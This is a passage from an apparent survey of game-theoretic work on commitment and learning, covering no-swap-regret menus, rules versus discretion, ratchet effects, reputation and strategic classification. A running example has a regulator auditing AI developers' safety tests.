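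In the audit game, the menu of a developer that always tests pairs testing with every audit rate, and the regulator chooses never to audit. The menu of a no-swap-regret developer contains testing at audit rates of at least one quarter, skipping at rates of at most one quarter, and mixtures of these. The regulator chooses testing at exactly one quarter, which is the Stackelberg outcome. In general, a no-swap-regret menu consists of every opponent strategy paired with a best response to it, and all mixtures of these pairs. If the learner has no weakly dominated actions, all no-swap-regret algorithms have this same menu, and the menu of every other no-regret algorithm contains it.

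The extra outcomes on a larger menu may hurt or help the learner. In the three-action game, exponential weights adds the outcome of playing Up for half the game and then Down, which the opponent exploits. In the contract example with three effort levels, a mean-based worker adds the free-fall outcome and gains from it.

An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm does at least as well against every possible opponent and better against some. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that all no-swap-regret algorithms are Pareto-optimal, while exponential weights is not in some games. They also prove that a no-regret algorithm with a flat-sided menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when its menu adds no outcome that is as bad for the learner as the worst outcome on the no-swap-regret menu. The extra outcome in the three-action game fails this test because it gives the learner an average of 0,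 which is also the worst the learner can get on the no-swap-regret menu.

Many algorithms pass the test, so there is no single best one. In many games, the algorithm that beats exponential weights is not a no-swap-regret algorithm. A learner can offer any convex menu that contains the no-swap-regret menu. The opponent uses a few opening rounds to signal which outcome it wants, and both sides then follow a schedule that produces it, with a no-swap-regret algorithm as the learner's fallback. *Menus*, a January 2026 survey by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, still recommends no-swap-regret algorithms as the "optimal" commitment for robust learning. These algorithms have the smallest menu of any Pareto-optimal no-regret algorithm, and they don't require the learner to guess what the opponent wants.

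A learner can use partial knowledge of what its opponent wants. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) studies a learner that knows the possible types of opponent and how likely each one is. The learner assigns an outcome to each type so that no type prefers another type's outcome or anything on the no-swap-regret menu. If the algorithm must be no-regret, the learner can compute the best assignment in polynomial time. This is surprising because finding the best single mixed strategy to commit to against several types is NP-hard.

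Without the no-regret requirement, the learner can back its offers with harsher threats, but planning becomes more difficult. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider give methods for maximizing the learner's average payoff that are fast only if the game is small or there are few types. They prove that a central step, checking whether an algorithm can hold every type to a given payoff, is NP-hard in general.

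### Several learners

A leader can exploit several learners even if each uses a no-swap-regret algorithm, as in the example of the two matching followers. If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single player and the problem would disappear. But competing firms may not trust each other enough to share them, and regulation may forbid it. Collina and colleagues therefore construct algorithms for learners that randomize independently.

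The algorithms steer play toward a common menu, which pairs each leader strategy with a Nash equilibrium among the learners and again allows mixtures. In every round, the learners measure how far past play has drifted from this menu. They then imagine a leader whose payoff rises the further it pushes play in the same direction, and play their part of a Nash equilibrium of the game with this imaginary leader. The real leader cannot increase the drift by more than the imaginary one would, so the average distance from the menu after T rounds is at most √(2/T), or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further step makes every outcome on the menu available, and the leader can then do no better in the long run than to play a fixed strategy. Each learner also has vanishing swap regret, and a modified version preserves this guarantee if another learner abandons the scheme.

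Collina and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can avoid these equilibrium computations in general. They take an arbitrary game between two learners and add a leader that can bet on one learner doing better by switching to a particular action. The leader's payoff is what that learner would gain from the switch. For example, suppose that learner 1 gets 1 if two coins match and learner 2 gets 1 if they differ. If learner 1 shows heads 60 percent of the time and learner 2 shows heads half the time, learner 2 would gain 0.1 by always showing tails, so the leader gets 0.1 by betting on that switch.

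The leader can see the learners' current probabilities, so it profits whenever they are out of equilibrium. Algorithms that keep the leader's average profit close to zero must therefore come close to a Nash equilibrium in some rounds. If such algorithms were always fast, they could quickly approximate an equilibrium in every two-player game, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The result concerns games with many actions. When the learners have two actions each, as in the coin game, the equilibrium is simple enough to compute by hand.

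## Theory: leaders that cannot bind themselves

A developer that relies on past audits to predict future ones can be slow to notice that the audits have stopped. The followers in this section instead predict what the leader will want to do after they have acted, and they disbelieve any announcement that the leader would then prefer not to follow.

### Plans that stop being optimal

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that houses there would be worth 5 to their owners, floods would do 12 of damage to them, and levees to prevent that damage would cost the government 8. The best outcome is that nobody builds, so the government announces that it will not pay for levees. But once the houses stand, paying 8 for levees is better than accepting damage of 12. People who foresee this build houses, the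 government builds the levees, and society is 3 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty.

Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if each decision is the best one given what people have already done, assuming later decisions will be chosen the same way. The best policy to announce often fails this test, as it does in the example even though the government is neither ignorant nor malicious. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, traces the problem to two conditions: people's present choices depend on the policy they expect, and those choices affect others.

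In the audit game, a regulator that promises to audit a quarter of releases would rather cancel the audits once developers have tested, because audits cost money and would find nothing. Developers foresee this, so the promise doesn't change their behavior. The two sides play the simultaneous game instead, where developers skip one test in six and the regulator earns −1.67 rather than −0.25. The regulator still audits a quarter of releases, as it promised, but it does worse because developers don't believe it would keep auditing if they all complied.

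A government that relies on data can run into the same problem. Kydland and Prescott simulated a policymaker that estimates how firms' investment responds to a tax credit, then sets the credit that would be best if that response stayed the same. The new policy changes the response, so the policymaker estimates it again and sets a new credit. The process usually settled on a consistent policy, but in every such case they found a simple rule that did better. In one example, the first two rounds improved results by the policymaker's own measure, but the final policy was worse than keeping the credit constant. In another, the economy's swings grew with every round. Similarly, a regulator that assumed full compliance would drop its audits, find tests skipped everywhere the next year and bring all the audits back.

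### Rules and discretion

Kydland and Prescott concluded that policymakers should follow simple rules that are hard to change. They suggested, for example, that changes to monetary and fiscal rules should take effect only two years after Congress passes them. With a similar delay, a regulator couldn't cancel the audit of a test that a developer had just run. It could only cancel audits of later tests, and developers would know about the change before deciding whether to run them.

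The drawback is that new information can make an old rule wrong. If competition doubles the developer's gain from an unaudited skip, the threshold audit rate rises to 40 percent, and a regulator bound to 25 percent earns −8.75 per release. If both sides know the new payoffs, a regulator with discretion still earns −1.67, because the developer's skipping rate in the simultaneous game depends only on the regulator's costs. Discretion is better for the regulator than a fixed rate of 25 percent if the chance of such a change is more than one in six.

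However, a regulator that foresaw the change could bind itself to 40 percent from the start and earn −0.40 in either case. It could also adopt a contingent rule, under which the audit rate rises with the developer's gain. The case for discretion is therefore strongest when nobody can describe the change in advance. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences makes the same distinction for monetary policy in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004). A contingent rule does better than discretion in the standard models, but a simple rule, such as a fixed exchange rate, may do worse because it prevents a response to unexpected shocks.

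Stokey also argues for rules on grounds that have little to do with time inconsistency. She suggests that officials who are short-sighted, incompetent or under pressure from interest groups cause many of the biggest policy mistakes. In her model, farsighted and short-sighted governments alternate at random. If short-sighted governments are common enough, a simple rule is worth having because it restrains them a great deal and does little harm when the government is farsighted.

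The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that governments leave policy to discretion but delegate it to someone who cares more about the goal than they do, such as a central banker who especially dislikes inflation. In the audit game, catching a skipped test is worth 5 to the regulator. Suppose the regulator lets an agency that values a catch at 19 decide whether to audit. This agency is willing to audit even if developers skip only one test in twenty, so they skip that often in equilibrium. The regulator's own payoff rises from −1.67 to about −0.68. Developers must still believe that the regulator won't overrule the agency, so delegation helps only if it is harder to reverse than an audit rate.

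### The ratchet effect

A leader may also be tempted to revise its terms after learning from the follower's behavior. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) describes how firms in planned economies held back production because a good year would bring a more demanding target. *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* cites similar behavior among factory workers and notes that companies often adjust sales quotas to past performance.

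Suppose a regulator pays a developer to test one release this year and another next year. The developer's cost per test is either 2 or 5, and only the developer knows which. The regulator wants both tests whatever they cost, but it cannot commit to next year's payment. If it learns the cost, it will pay exactly that next year. Otherwise it will pay 5, because a high-cost developer would refuse anything lower.

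To learn the cost this year, the regulator offers x to a developer that admits to a low cost and 5 to any other. The developer's total gains over the two years are:

| True cost | Claims a low cost | Claims a high cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (x − 2) + 0 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| 5 | (x − 5) + 0 | 0 |

The low-cost developer earns 6 by imitating a high-cost one, so it admits its cost only if x is at least 8. But if x is 8, the high-cost developer also claims a low cost, gains 3 this year, and leaves next year when the regulator offers it 2. Martimort, Semenov and Stole (2015), in *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement*, call this a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy. Preventing it requires x to be at most 5, so no payment separates the two types. Even if the developer values next year's gains at a tenth of this year's, x must be at least 5.3 for the low-cost developer to admit its cost, which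 is still above 5.

The regulator can do better by also varying the amount of work. If it could commit, it would offer the same choice in both years: one test for 5 or two tests for 7. The low-cost developer would be willing to run two, since it gains 3 either way, and the high-cost developer would run one. Without commitment, a developer that runs two tests reveals its low cost and gains nothing next year, so the regulator has to pay it 10 this year. A high-cost developer would only break even at that price, so the offer still separates the two, but barely. With a third year, the low-cost developer would need 13 to run two tests in the first year, and the high-cost developer would again take the money and leave.

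*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) proved a stronger result for a regulator that cannot commit beyond the current period and a firm whose cost may lie anywhere in a range. No first-period payment scheme leads every type of firm to reveal its cost, because a firm can gain by posing as one with slightly higher costs. Its own contract was already the best one for it, so what it loses now by posing is proportional to the square of the difference in costs. What it gains in the next period is proportional to the difference itself, so the gain exceeds the loss when the difference is small.

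With only two types of firm, Freixas and colleagues find that the planner can sometimes get the firm to reveal its type, but may have to offer terms that would be wasteful in a single period. They expect the bonus per unit of output to be higher than in a one-period scheme. A higher bonus makes holding back more expensive for a productive firm.

Laffont and Tirole defend the assumption of no commitment by noting that an administration cannot bind its successors. If the regulator could commit fully, it would offer the same scheme in both periods and ignore what it learned in the first. Partial commitment can also help, as in work they cite by David Baron and David Besanko, where the regulator must treat the firm fairly in the second period and firms of different types can then reveal themselves in the first.

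### When other followers see the broken promise

A developer that reveals its cost and is then underpaid can do little except leave. *Turning the Ratchet* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2025) studies a principal that deals with a very large number of agents, all of whom see whether it keeps its promises. If it breaks a promise, the low-cost agents that haven't yet revealed themselves never will.

In the best scheme that elicits information, some low-cost agents reveal themselves in every period, and all do so eventually. The principal pays each of them more than its cost for several periods and then only its cost. It can't pay the whole reward at once, because high-cost agents would take the money and leave. In every period, the principal could break its promises and save what it still owes the agents that recently revealed themselves, but it would then learn nothing from those that haven't yet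 done so.

Revelation works only if that information is valuable enough. In the paper's numerical example, a high-cost agent's unit cost of output is 3. If a low-cost agent's unit cost is 2, knowing an agent's type is worth 0.17 to the principal and the cheapest way of eliciting it costs about 0.14 on the same scale, so all low-cost agents reveal themselves if everyone is patient enough. If the low-cost agent's unit cost is 2.5, the information is worth only 0.07 and eliciting it costs at least 0.085, so the principal does not try.

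The scheme also needs a supply of agents that have not yet revealed themselves. With a fixed, finite group and very patient players, the principal has nothing more to learn after the last revelation, so it would exploit everyone. The last agent foresees this and stays silent. The agent before it then becomes the last and stays silent too, and so on until nobody reveals anything. A regulator of a few large AI developers is closer to this fixed-group case. Ekmekci and colleagues show that turnover can solve the problem, because newcomers bring new information and the principal has less time to exploit the agents it already knows.

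### Commitment through the cost of changing course

Many leaders can revise their plans, but only at a cost. *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (Caruana and Einav, 2008) models two players who must act at a fixed deadline. Before then, they announce their intended actions and can change their announcements as often as they like. The cost of a change rises from zero at the start to more than any possible gain by the deadline. Each player receives the payoff from the final actions, minus the costs of any changes they made.

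In their main example, a firm considers entering a market, and the incumbent can prepare to fight it. The incumbent's payoff comes first:

| | Enter | Stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 2, −10 | 10, 0 |
| Don't fight | 5, 3 | 12, 0 |

A change at time t costs t, and the players take turns at very short intervals until the deadline at time 20. One can solve the game by working backwards:

- After time 10, no change is worth its cost.
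- Until time 10, an entrant that faces a fight withdraws, which raises its payoff from −10 to 0.
- Until time 5, an incumbent that faces entry starts a fight, because the entrant will withdraw and the incumbent will get 10 instead of 5.
- A firm that has stayed out can gain at most 3 by entering, so it would have to do so before time 3, when the incumbent can still respond.

The entrant therefore stays out from the start, and the incumbent earns 12 without fighting. If each firm could choose only once, the incumbent would earn 10 by moving first and 5 by moving second.

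Caruana and Einav prove that every such game with two players and two actions has a single equilibrium, except in cases with exact ties. If both players can move often enough, the equilibrium depends on when each change becomes too costly for each player, regardless of who moves first. The payoffs and switching costs determine that timing. If the incumbent fights and the entrant enters, each wants the other to back down. The incumbent would gain only 3 by backing down and the entrant would gain 10, so the incumbent is locked in first and the entrant gives way.

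The same method works for the audit game if each side can see what the other is preparing, for example whether the regulator has hired auditors and whether the developer has booked a test. Suppose a change at time t lowers the payoff of the side that makes it by t. A developer that plans to skip and faces an audit can gain by switching to a test until time 3. The regulator can gain by responding to a planned skip until time 5, because catching a skip raises its payoff by 5 even if the developer no longer switches. The developer therefore plans to test from the start, and the regulator never audits. The regulator earns 0, more than its Stackelberg value of −0.25, because it can wait to see what the developer does.

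Now suppose that each change of plan costs the regulator ten times as much as the developer. Before time 3, a planned audit still makes the developer go back to testing, so responding to a planned skip raises the regulator's payoff from −10 to −1. At ten times the cost, that gain of 9 justifies a response only until time 0.9, but the developer can profitably switch to skipping until time 1. To prevent a switch between those times, the regulator has to plan an audit from the start, and it earns −1. Its high switching costs make this plan credible but also prevent it from responding to a late switch. Both results assume that the regulator can observe the developer's plans, whereas real regulators often audit because they cannot observe them.

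A revision can even be part of the plan, as in another of Caruana and Einav's games:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 13, 3 | 1, 10 |
| Down | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

The row player always prefers Up, but if it announced Up immediately, the column player would choose Right, leaving the row player with 1. The row player therefore announces Down, and the column player responds with Left, its best response. At time 7, switching from Left to Right becomes too expensive for the column player, and the row player pays 7 to switch to Up, ending with 6. The column player foresees this but still chooses Left, because the row player would not find it worthwhile to switch to Up if the column player chose Right.

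With three or more players, the result can depend on who moves next, however short the intervals are. The theory therefore makes less definite predictions about a regulator that faces several developers.

### When partial commitment is worse than none

A leader may be able to rule out some actions without committing to a particular one. A firm that builds a large plant, for instance, commits to a range of output. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) shows that such partial commitment can leave the leader worse off than if it could not commit at all.

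In their example, two firms choose outputs x and y, and the leader's profit is x − xy − 0.6x². The follower's profit has the same form. The leader first selects one of the ranges available to it, and then both firms choose their outputs simultaneously:

| Ranges available to the leader | Leader's output | Leader's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Each exact output | 1 | 0.40 |
| Only the full range | 0.45 | 0.124 |
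| Below 1.5, or 1.5 and above | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Between 1/8 and 1/3, or everything else | 1/3 | 0.081 |

The last row shows the worse of two equilibria. If the leader selects "everything else", the follower expects it to produce 1/8 and so produces 0.73 itself. The leader's best reply would be about 0.23, but it has ruled that out. Of the remaining outputs, 1/8 is the most profitable, so the follower's expectation is correct and the leader earns 0.024. To avoid this, the leader selects the other range and produces 1/3. In the better equilibrium, the follower expects an output of 0.45 after "everything else", and the leader earns 0.124.

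Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the leader never earns less than its lowest payoff without commitment if the ranges are intervals that do not overlap and leave no gaps. The same guarantee holds if the leader may decline to commit, or if both sides always expect the equilibrium that is best for the leader. Otherwise, a menu with the wrong gaps or overlaps can push the leader's payoff below that level. A legislature could create such a menu by making an agency choose between moderate penalties and a combination of very light and very heavy ones.

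### When followers cannot tell how bound the leader is

Developers may not know how hard it would be for a regulator to drop a rule. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this kind of uncertainty with a borrower as the leader. The borrower offers an interest rate r, and an investor decides how much to lend. If the borrower defaults, a court gives their collateral to the investor, so a borrower with more collateral is less tempted to default.

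If a borrower offers an interest rate r, an investor who is sure of repayment lends an amount equal to r, and the borrower earns r − r². The borrower earns the most, 0.25, at a rate of 50 percent, but the promise to repay is credible only if the borrower's collateral is worth at least 0.75. A borrower known to have collateral of 0.1 can credibly offer only about 9 percent and earns 0.083. If the investor cannot observe the collateral and some borrowers have only 0.1, Li finds that every borrower offers about 9 percent and earns 0.083, however rare the borrowers with 0.1 are.

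To see why, suppose that 80 percent of borrowers have ample collateral and that all borrowers offer 50 percent. The investor expects one in five to default and lends 0.2. A strong borrower repays and earns 0.1, and a weak one defaults and earns 0.3. Now suppose a strong borrower instead offers slightly less than 20 percent. An investor sure of repayment would lend almost 0.2 at this rate, so the strong borrower would earn about 0.16. A weak borrower would lose by making the same offer, because its loan would be slightly smaller and it never pays the interest anyway. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower, and the original arrangement breaks down.

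But strong borrowers can't regularly offer the lower rate either, because weak borrowers, who would otherwise earn 0.083, would copy it, default and earn almost 0.3. In the only stable outcome, every borrower offers what the weakest could credibly promise.

This conclusion depends on the Intuitive Criterion, a standard assumption about how people interpret unexpected offers. Under this assumption, the investor does not attribute an offer to a type of borrower that could only lose by making it if another type could gain. Without it, the arrangement at 50 percent is also an equilibrium, and the investor and both types of borrower are better off there.

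Li concludes that disclosing information about commitment power helps only if it raises the worst case. A borrower whose credit rating places it in a band can borrow on the terms of the weakest borrower in that band. By analogy, a regulator would gain from showing that a rule is harder to repeal than developers assumed in their worst case, but not from raising only their average estimate.

Li's result does not carry over to the audit game, so the analogy is limited. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a statute binds the regulator to its announced audit rate, and the developer can't tell whether it does. If the regulator announces 32 percent in either case, the developer expects an audit at least 25.6 percent of the time, even if an unbound regulator never audits, and therefore tests. The bound regulator earns −0.32, far more than the −1.67 it would get if the developer knew it was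 free to cancel. Announcing a lower rate would not prove that the regulator is bound, because an unbound regulator would lose nothing by doing the same as long as the developer still tested. The Intuitive Criterion therefore doesn't rule out this equilibrium. In the lending example, by contrast, the slightly smaller loan deters weak borrowers from copying strong ones.

Li's model also covers only a single transaction. In the earlier models of lasting relationships that Li cites, hidden commitment power does affect the contract, because a leader that breaks its word puts future dealings at risk.

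## Theory: followers that judge a leader by its record

Followers may believe a leader that has kept its word so far, even if it cannot bind itself. The followers in this section don't know whether the leader would carry out its plan in any case or drop it once they had acted on it, so they judge the leader by its record.

### How long followers can stay unconvinced

Suppose each release comes from a different developer, who knows which earlier releases the regulator audited. The developers believe there is a small probability that the regulator is committed, which here means that it audits every release whatever happens. Otherwise it is an ordinary regulator that maximizes its own payoff.

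Levine and Fudenberg (1989) proved in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* that, in games of this kind, a patient enough leader earns at least close to what it would earn by committing to its best single action. This holds in every Nash equilibrium. In the audit game, that action is to audit every release, which earns −1. If developers were sure that the regulator was ordinary, even a patient regulator would earn close to −5 in some equilibria, according to a formula in Manea's *Reputation* (2016).

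The proof counts the rounds in which followers can remain unconvinced. Let μ_t be the probability that developers give to the regulator being committed before round t, and let P_t be the probability that they give to an audit in that round. A committed regulator audits for certain, so by Bayes' rule an audit changes their belief to

μ_(t+1) = μ_t / P_t.

Suppose that developers test only if they think an audit has a probability of at least q. In each round when they are unconvinced, P_t is below q, so an audit multiplies μ by more than 1/q. In the other rounds, an audit never lowers μ. Since μ cannot exceed 1, a regulator that audits every release meets at most

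ln μ₀ / ln q

unconvinced developers, where μ₀ is the initial belief.

A developer that gains 3 from an unaudited skip and loses 1 from an audited one has a threshold q of 75 percent. If μ₀ is 1 percent, the limit is then 4.605/0.288, or 16 unconvinced rounds. Sixteen such rounds raise the belief to at least 99.8 percent, and a seventeenth would raise it above 100 percent, which is impossible. In the original audit game the threshold is 25 percent, so the limit is only 3 rounds. The unconvinced rounds can come at any point in the game. To be convinced, developers only have to expect the regulator to audit, even if they doubt that it is committed.

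Let δ be the value today of one point in the next round. In the worst case, all 16 unconvinced developers come first, and the regulator earns −5 from each and −1 in every later round. Its discounted average is −1.59 if δ is 0.99, hardly better than the −1.67 it gets in the simultaneous game, and −1.06 if δ is 0.999. An ordinary regulator could always audit every release, so its equilibrium payoff can't be lower than this worst-case average. The theorem doesn't rule out that it could earn more by sometimes breaking its word.

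Reputation can matter even in a game with a known end. In *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, Wolitzky (2024) explains a 1982 result about a chain store that faces one possible competitor per round. A fight costs each side 1. If the store gives way, it gets 0 and the competitor gets 1. If the competitor stays out, the store earns more than 1. When everyone knows that the store is ordinary, every competitor enters, because an ordinary store would not fight the last competitor, so it would gain nothing by fighting the one before, and so on back to the first. But if competitors think there is a 1 percent chance that the store always fights, they stay out until the last six rounds, whether the game has 100 rounds or 1,000.

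### Randomized commitments

A regulator with a reputation for auditing 30 percent of releases would earn −0.30, much better than −1. Fudenberg and Levine extended their theorem to such randomized commitments in 1992. A single unaudited release no longer proves that the regulator is ordinary, but developers also learn less from each audit.

The limit now holds on average. Suppose that the regulator audits 30 percent of releases while developers expect 25 percent. Each release then raises the logarithm of their belief in commitment by an average of

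0.3 ln(0.3/0.25) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.75) = 0.0064.

That logarithm starts at −4.6 for a belief of 1 percent and cannot exceed 0, so the regulator meets at most about 720 unconvinced developers on average. The same calculation for other rates, each with an initial belief of 1 percent, gives:

| Audit rate | Regulator's payoff once developers test | Limit on unconvinced rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.30 | 719 |
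| 40% | −0.40 | 85 |
| 50% | −0.50 | 32 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 3 |

An audit rate close to the threshold requires less auditing in the long run, but a reputation for it takes a long time to establish, and the regulator earns about −8.5 from each unconvinced developer in the meantime. A less patient regulator therefore does better with a reputation for more frequent audits.

### When the record is noisy

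Followers often see only imperfect signs of what a leader did. In the following game, a firm chooses its effort, and a buyer who cannot see it chooses the expensive or the cheap version of a product. The firm's payoff comes first:

| | Expensive | Cheap |
|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose later buyers see only reviews, which are good 90 percent of the time after high effort and 30 percent of the time after low effort. If buyers know the firm is ordinary, it can earn at most 1.83 per round, because they must sometimes punish it for bad reviews it didn't deserve to keep it working hard. If buyers think there is some chance that the firm is a type that always works hard, a patient ordinary firm can count on earning nearly 2 per round.

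Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that this kind of reputation is temporary. If the firm is ordinary, buyers eventually become almost certain of it in every equilibrium. Suppose instead that their belief that the firm is committed settled at some positive level. They would then learn nothing more from reviews, so they would have to expect an ordinary firm to work as hard as a committed one. But after such a long record, one more bad review would hardly change their minds, so the ordinary firm would gain by working less, and the buyers' expectation would be wrong.

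The proof requires that every signal can follow every action, and that followers can learn how the leader is behaving from enough signals. The followers must also have a single best response to the commitment, and the leader must have an incentive to deviate from it. If followers see every action, a reputation for always taking the same action can last, because a regulator that claims to audit every release loses its reputation the first time it skips one. But Cripps and colleagues note that their result still covers randomized commitments when followers see every action, because a regulator that claims to audit 30 percent of releases can skip an audit without revealing that it has deviated.

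This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which concerns the leader's payoff as calculated at the start. With δ at 0.99, the first 500 rounds make up over 99 percent of that payoff. The reputation may fade later, and followers who arrive after it fades can still be worse off.

Replacing the leader from time to time can restore the effect. Wolitzky describes a model in which each round has a small chance of bringing in a new leader, who may also be committed. If that chance is 1 percent and 1 percent of new leaders are committed, the leader's payoff at any point satisfies the bound for an initial belief of 1 in 10,000 that the leader is committed. The possible loss is only about twice as large as for a belief of 1 in 100, because it is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the belief.

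Followers also need to know what a committed leader's record would look like. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, proves that a tiny error about this can eliminate the benefit of reputation. Suppose buyers think a committed firm would get 91 percent good reviews instead of 90. No amount of effort produces 91 percent, so in the long run the reviews match what buyers expect from a hardworking ordinary firm better than what they expect from a committed one. A very patient firm then earns at most 1.83 again. In Vong's example, citizens may treat price rises from supply disruptions as evidence that a central bank isn't committed to low inflation.

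The exact condition is that no mixture of the leader's actions produces the signals that followers expect from a committed leader. If some mixture does, the leader can still build a reputation for that mixture. For example, a firm committed to working hard 60 percent of the time would get 66 percent good reviews. If buyers expect 67 percent, the firm can still build a reputation by working hard slightly more often. Small errors also take a long time to do harm. If buyers expect an ordinary firm to work hard and it does, an error of one percentage point halves their odds that the firm is committed about every 1,200 reviews.

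### When followers remember only recent rounds

In a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz, followers see only the last K rounds, and the leader's reputation moves in cycles. Wolitzky explains that the leader exploits its followers as soon as its record over those K rounds is clean, then gradually rebuilds their trust. The model assumes that the leader gains more from exploiting followers when they trust it more.

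Pei (2024), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, assumes the opposite and gets a different result. A seller can customize its goods or supply standard ones, and a buyer can keep the whole order or return part of it. Customizing costs the seller more if the buyer returns goods, because customized goods are hard to resell. Buyers see how many of the last K orders the seller customized, but not the sequence or how long the seller has been in business. Pei proves that a patient seller can secure close to its commitment payoff even if K is 1.

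This is because a seller with a good record never lets it lapse intending to restore it later. Restoring it would require customizing while buyers distrusted the seller and returned goods. If that were worthwhile, continuing to customize while buyers trusted the seller would be even more worthwhile. Buyers who see a good recent record can therefore expect it to continue.

A longer memory can hurt the buyers. Suppose a buyer keeps the whole order unless the chance of getting standard goods is above 20 percent. If K is 10 and the seller cheats on every tenth order, a buyer who sees one lapse in the last ten orders puts the chance of another at about 10 percent and keeps the goods, so the seller is never punished for cheating. If K is 3 and the seller cheats on every third order, the buyer puts the chance at about a third and returns part of the order. Pei proves that buyers get close to their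 best possible payoff in every equilibrium if and only if K is below a cutoff.

The audit game does not satisfy Pei's assumption. Cancelling an audit raises the regulator's payoff by 1 if the developer tests but lowers it by 5 if the developer skips, so the regulator is most tempted to cancel when developers trust it. The game is closer to the model with cycles, in which a leader periodically uses up its reputation and rebuilds it.

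A few large developers that deal with the same regulator for years may be harder to convince than a series of new ones. Wolitzky explains why this can happen with long-lived followers in general. A follower that has never complied may have seen the leader carry out its threat every time, but it hasn't seen how the leader responds to compliance, so it may still fear that the leader would do something worse if it complied.

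### Followers that respond to an average of past commitments

Followers may also use the record more simply, by responding to a weighted average of the leader's current and past commitments, such as the plain average of the last B. *Responding to Promises* (Hebbar and Langbort, 2025) models a leader who faces such followers, of several types, in an unpredictable order. The followers make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their payoff more. They choose each action with probability proportional to e^(ηu), where u is the action's expected payoff against the average commitment and η measures how accurately they choose. A small change in the average therefore changes their behavior only slightly.

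The leader knows the payoffs of every type and η, and learns each follower's type after the round. Its algorithm has three steps:

1. Before the first round, it draws a random bonus for each of its actions.
2. In each round, it finds the commitment that would have earned the most against all the previous followers if they had responded to that commitment alone, with the bonuses added in.
3. It makes that commitment and records the new follower's type.

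Large bonuses keep the commitment from changing much with each new follower. Over T rounds, the leader's expected regret compared with the best fixed commitment is at most of order √(BT), so if B stays fixed, the average regret per round approaches zero as T grows. If followers instead discount older commitments by a factor γ per round, the bound is of order √(T/(1 − γ)).

Part of this regret arises because the followers respond to the average commitment and not to the current one. A sudden revision makes the difference large. In the audit game, suppose that η is 10 and B is 10, and that the regulator raises its audit rate from 10 to 40 percent:

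| Round after the change | Average audit rate | Probability of skipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 99% |
| 3 | 19% | 92% |
| 5 | 25% | 50% |
| 7 | 31% | 8% |
| 10 | 40% | 0.2% |

The regulator pays for the extra audits immediately, but developers skip about 4.5 more tests than they would if they responded only to the new rate. The regulator loses about 34 points as a result, or about 72 with a memory of 20 rounds.

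The regulator's best fixed rate with these developers is about 40 percent. If it cuts the rate to 10 percent for two rounds and then restores it, it gains 0.3 points in those two rounds but loses 1.5 points over the next nine, because the two low rates stay in the average that developers use to judge it.

Hebbar and Langbort suggest that their theorem gives the leader a reason to honor its promises. But in their model the leader always plays what it announces, so the theorem doesn't compare keeping a promise with breaking it. The algorithm is also slow to run, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the best commitment in step 2 for general games.

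### The slower side leads

How fast each side changes its strategy can determine which one leads. Research on strategic classification studies decision rules that people adapt to, such as credit scores and spam filters, and usually treats the decision-maker as the leader. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) shows that the roles reverse if the decision-maker updates its rule much faster than people adapt.

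If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write emails that get past it. But if the operator retrains the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to consider how the next filter will respond. Zrnic and colleagues also mention ride-sharing drivers who log off together so that the pricing algorithm raises fares, then log back on.

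In their model, the slower side moves once per period and the faster side moves τ times. They prove one result for each order, as τ becomes very large:

- **Slow decision-maker.** The people have no regret within each period, so on average they come close to a best response to the current rule. The decision-maker makes small random changes to its rule and learns from the results. If its loss after people have responded is a convex function of the rule and does not change too abruptly, its average loss approaches the lowest it could achieve as leader.
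- **Fast decision-maker.** The rule reaches a best response before people act again. The people's average loss approaches the lowest they could achieve as leaders, provided they have no regret even when they take the rule's reaction into account. Their behavior must also depend continuously on what they have seen.

Ordinary regret holds the other side's moves fixed, so it isn't enough in the second case. For example, a spammer has to learn how well a new trick works once the filter has adapted to it. Neither result covers two sides that update at similar speeds. Under stronger assumptions, though, a fixed, moderately large τ is enough for a slow decision-maker.

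Both sides can prefer the people to lead. In one example, a decision-maker uses linear regression to predict an outcome from a score, and people can raise their scores by up to 2 units without changing the outcome. The best weight on the score is 1 if nobody manipulates it and 1/(1 + m²) if everyone raises it by m:

| Leader | Manipulation m | Weight on the score | People's gain | Decision-maker's loss from manipulation |
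|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| People | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

People manipulate as much as they can when the decision-maker leads, because they take the weight as given, but they hold back when they lead themselves, because more manipulation would reduce the weight. If they could raise their scores by at most 1 unit, both orders would give the same result. Zrnic and colleagues prove that in a logistic regression model, too, neither side does worse when people lead, and they find the same advantage in simulations.

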